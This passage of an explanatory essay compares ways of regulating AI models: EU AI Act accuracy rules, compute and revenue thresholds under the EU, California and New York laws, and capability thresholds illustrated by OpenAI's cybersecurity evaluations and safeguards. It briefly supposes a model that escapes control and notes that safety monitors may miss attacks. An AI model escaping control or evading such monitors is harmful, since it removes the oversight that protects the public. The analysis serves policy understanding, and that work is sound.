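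The delay in standards has also pushed back the law's deadlines. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment of 8 July 2026 known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. Article 15 now applies to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned, and to products under Annex I from 2 August 2028, twelve months later (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). If the accuracy standard is not ready by December 2027, the provider of the call software will have to justify its chosen error rate without a presumption of conformity.

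### Compute as a trigger

General-purpose models have no single purpose from which a provider could derive an error rate, so the Act gives their developers separate duties, which have applied since August 2025. The heaviest duties apply to models with systemic risk, the risk that the most capable models cause large-scale harm across the EU. Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

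A common approximation for the training compute $C$ of a language model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens takes about $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ operations, slightly more than the threshold. With half as many parameters, it would take $6 \times 10^{24}$ and fall below it.

A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as its capabilities and number of users. The developer of any model in the class must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. These duties, which start from a property of the training run, do not require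 the model itself to have any particular property.

California and New York use a threshold ten times as high and combine it with revenue. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or have begun to. Those with annual revenue above \$500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, have additional duties. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators first passed relied partly on training cost, with a threshold of \$100 million, but later amendments introduced California's revenue test.

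| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | More than $10^{25}$ operations | More than $10^{26}$ operations | More than $10^{26}$ operations |
| Annual revenue | No limit | More than \$500 million for the heavier duties | More than \$500 million |
| Main duties | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, secure the model | Publish a safety framework (large developers) and a report on each new model | Publish and follow a safety framework |
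| Time to report a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |

A hypothetical start-up with \$50 million in revenue trains a model with $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. The EU's systemic-risk duties apply if it offers the model in the EU, but California does not require it to publish a safety framework. A hypothetical retailer with \$5 billion in revenue trains a model with $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations. The EU duties apply under the same condition, but the two state laws do not apply at all.

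A company's revenue shows whether it can afford to comply, but not whether its model is dangerous. The start-up's model used six times as much compute as the retailer's and might do more harm if it escaped control. A revenue test spares small firms the paperwork but leaves out some models that a compute test alone would include.

### The argument for compute thresholds

The argument for using compute runs as follows:

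1. Models that take more compute to train are more capable.
2. More capable models pose greater risks.
3. Developers can measure training compute early, before anyone uses the model.
4. Compute can therefore show early which models need scrutiny.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, make perhaps the strongest case for using compute thresholds in regulation. They regard compute as a useful initial filter because it correlates with capability and is easy to quantify, but they advise against using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and concludes that the thresholds in current policy are shortsighted and likely to fail to reduce risk.

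The first premise has good support among models built with similar methods. Their prediction error on text falls steadily as compute rises, over many orders of magnitude. But methods improve, and *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, which is almost a threefold reduction each year.

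If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that took $10^{25}$ operations takes, after three years,

$$\frac{10^{25}}{3^3} \approx 4 \times 10^{23}$$

A developer could then build an equally capable model with 4 percent of the compute that triggers the presumption. That is only a few times the $10^{23}$ operations that the Commission's guidelines treat as a sign that a model is general-purpose.

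Before legislators adjust a threshold, they have to decide what it should track. To catch a fixed dangerous capability, the threshold has to fall 27-fold in those three years. To catch only the most advanced models, it has to rise 64-fold if the largest training runs grow fourfold a year (an invented rate). Starting from $10^{25}$, the two thresholds would end up differing by a factor of more than 1,700. The AI Act defines systemic risk by reference to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold. A concern about weapons favours lowering it, because instructions for making a weapon remain just as dangerous when better models appear.

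Compute is also a poor guide to particular dangerous capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had almost the same training compute as their unfiltered counterparts but scored at chance on some questions related to biological threats. A compute threshold treats both kinds of model alike, so it gives a developer no reason to filter.

The second premise is plausible for general-purpose models because a model that can plan and write software well can help with more kinds of attack, and because nobody knows all the systems that will use it. But harm also depends on the system around the model, and specialised models can be dangerous with much less compute. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, therefore set a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ operations for models in general and $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

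The third premise is the best supported. If a developer plans to use 10,000 chips, each performing $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, it can calculate before training starts that the run will pass $10^{25}$ operations after about 29 days. Tests for dangerous capabilities, by contrast, need at least a partly trained model.

Some compute is harder to assign to a model. A developer may train a small model on the answers of a much larger one, in which case the small model's own training run excludes most of the computation behind its abilities. Under the Act's recitals, the total should include synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, but a developer who buys synthetic data may not know how much compute was used to generate it. A model can also become more capable by spending longer on each answer, and a threshold on training compute does not count that extra computation.

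These objections rule out compute as a measure of risk, but not as a filter. If the filter wrongly includes a harmless model, its developer has to run some unnecessary evaluations. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error, and it will become more common as compute requirements fall, unless regulators use their power to designate models below the threshold.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer commits to additional safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets two such thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

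Laws increasingly refer to such thresholds without setting them. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary guide to the Act's duties, has a chapter for models with systemic risk. Developers who sign the code agree to examine four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They define measurable risk tiers based on a model's capabilities and decide, with a safety margin, whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

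Compute thresholds therefore determine which developers have to test for dangerous capabilities, and capability thresholds, applied to the test results, determine what those developers do next. The Commission presents the Code as comparable to a harmonised standard, but signing it brings no presumption of conformity. European Parliament Research notes that, as of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models.

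### From a test result to a safeguard

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model for programming, illustrates the whole sequence. OpenAI used three kinds of cybersecurity test. In capture-the-flag exercises, the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and retrieve hidden text. The second kind measures how consistently it can exploit known vulnerabilities in web applications. In the third, it has to plan and carry out a complete attack in a simulated network.

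OpenAI treats strong results on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for the High level, so a clear failure on any one of them can rule High out. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High but could not rule it out, so it treated the model as High as a precaution. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI launched at that level for cybersecurity.

In response to the classification, OpenAI trained the model not to help with harmful requests, monitored its use for signs of attacks, and reserved some sensitive abilities for vetted users. Most of these measures act on the system around the model. OpenAI could infer from the test result that safeguards were needed, but not how often a monitor may miss an attack.

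This sequence requires judgement at several points. The definition of High refers to reasonably well-defended targets, and somebody has to decide whether the simulated network resembles one. Real companies have staff who notice intrusions and respond, so they are harder to attack than a simulation without defenders. Somebody also has to decide what counts as a strong result. Suppose a model succeeds in 12 of 15 simulated networks. Even if the networks are a fair sample of real ones, the 95 percent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 52 to 96 percent.

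A test score is also a lower limit on what the model can do. Attackers may give it better tools, more time or further training than the testers did. As with robustness scores, a weak test makes the model look safer than it is.

The precautionary decision depended on a judgement about which mistake is worse. If OpenAI had required proof before adding safeguards, the same test results would have led to a launch without them. A rule that requires developers to act when they cannot rule out a capability is more protective, but as models improve, they will pass every available test, and the tests will no longer distinguish a model slightly above the threshold from one far above it.

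### Comparing the approaches

The three approaches differ in what regulators can measure and in who has to act.

| | Required properties (Articles 10 and 15) | Compute and revenue triggers | Capability thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can anyone measure the property? | Accuracy yes, for a stated use; "sufficiently representative" only with an agreed metric | Yes, and before training ends | Partly, and only on a trained model |
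| How well does it predict harm? | Potentially well, if the metric reflects the harm of each error | Weakly, and less well as methods improve | Better than compute, but without the effect of the surrounding system |
| How could a company game it? | Choose a flattering metric or describe the purpose narrowly | Stay just below the limit | Test weakly or rewrite the threshold |
| Who bears the duty? | Mainly the system's provider | The model's developer | The model's developer, under rules it has largely written |

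Properties that are easier to measure tend to be worse predictors of harm. An inspector can check a compute figure against purchase records and electricity bills, but the figure is the same whether a company uses the model to write advertisements or to rank emergency calls. The share of life-threatening calls that the software ranks too low is a much more direct measure of harm, but to calculate it the provider needs thousands of reliably labeled calls from the city where dispatchers will use the software.

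A developer could easily avoid the compute trigger. Training the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier calculation on 8 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion would reduce the total to $9.6 \times 10^{24}$ operations, just below the threshold, probably with only a small loss of capability. A revenue test is harder to avoid where the law counts affiliates' revenue, as California's does, because a large company cannot escape it by moving its training to a subsidiary with no sales.

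Whether a system counts as high-risk depends partly on how its provider describes its purpose, which is a weak point. The draft guidelines of May 2026 treated software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance as a safety component, because a failure could cause an explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning. The July amendment narrowed the definition. Its recitals define a safety function by the provider's intended purpose and exclude systems meant solely to optimise performance. A provider therefore has more reason to describe such software as an efficiency feature, although a failure would be just as dangerous. The draft guidelines close another loophole by treating linked AI systems with a joint high-risk purpose as one system.

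Capability thresholds depend most on the good faith of the company that applies them. The developer chooses the tests, decides how hard to try to draw out the capability, and interprets the results. It can also revise its framework if a threshold becomes inconvenient. SB 53 makes such changes visible by requiring large developers to publish a revised framework and their reasons within 30 days. Outside testers would be a stronger check if they had access to the model without its safeguards and enough time to find out what it can do.

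The duty sometimes falls on a company that lacks the necessary information. Suppose a small firm builds the emergency-call software on another company's general-purpose language model. The firm is the provider of the high-risk system, so it has to show that the system is accurate and secure, but it has never seen the language model's training data. The Act requires the model's developer to give such firms documentation about the model's capabilities and limits. But like the airline with its maintenance reports, the firm still has to measure the model's errors on its own calls.
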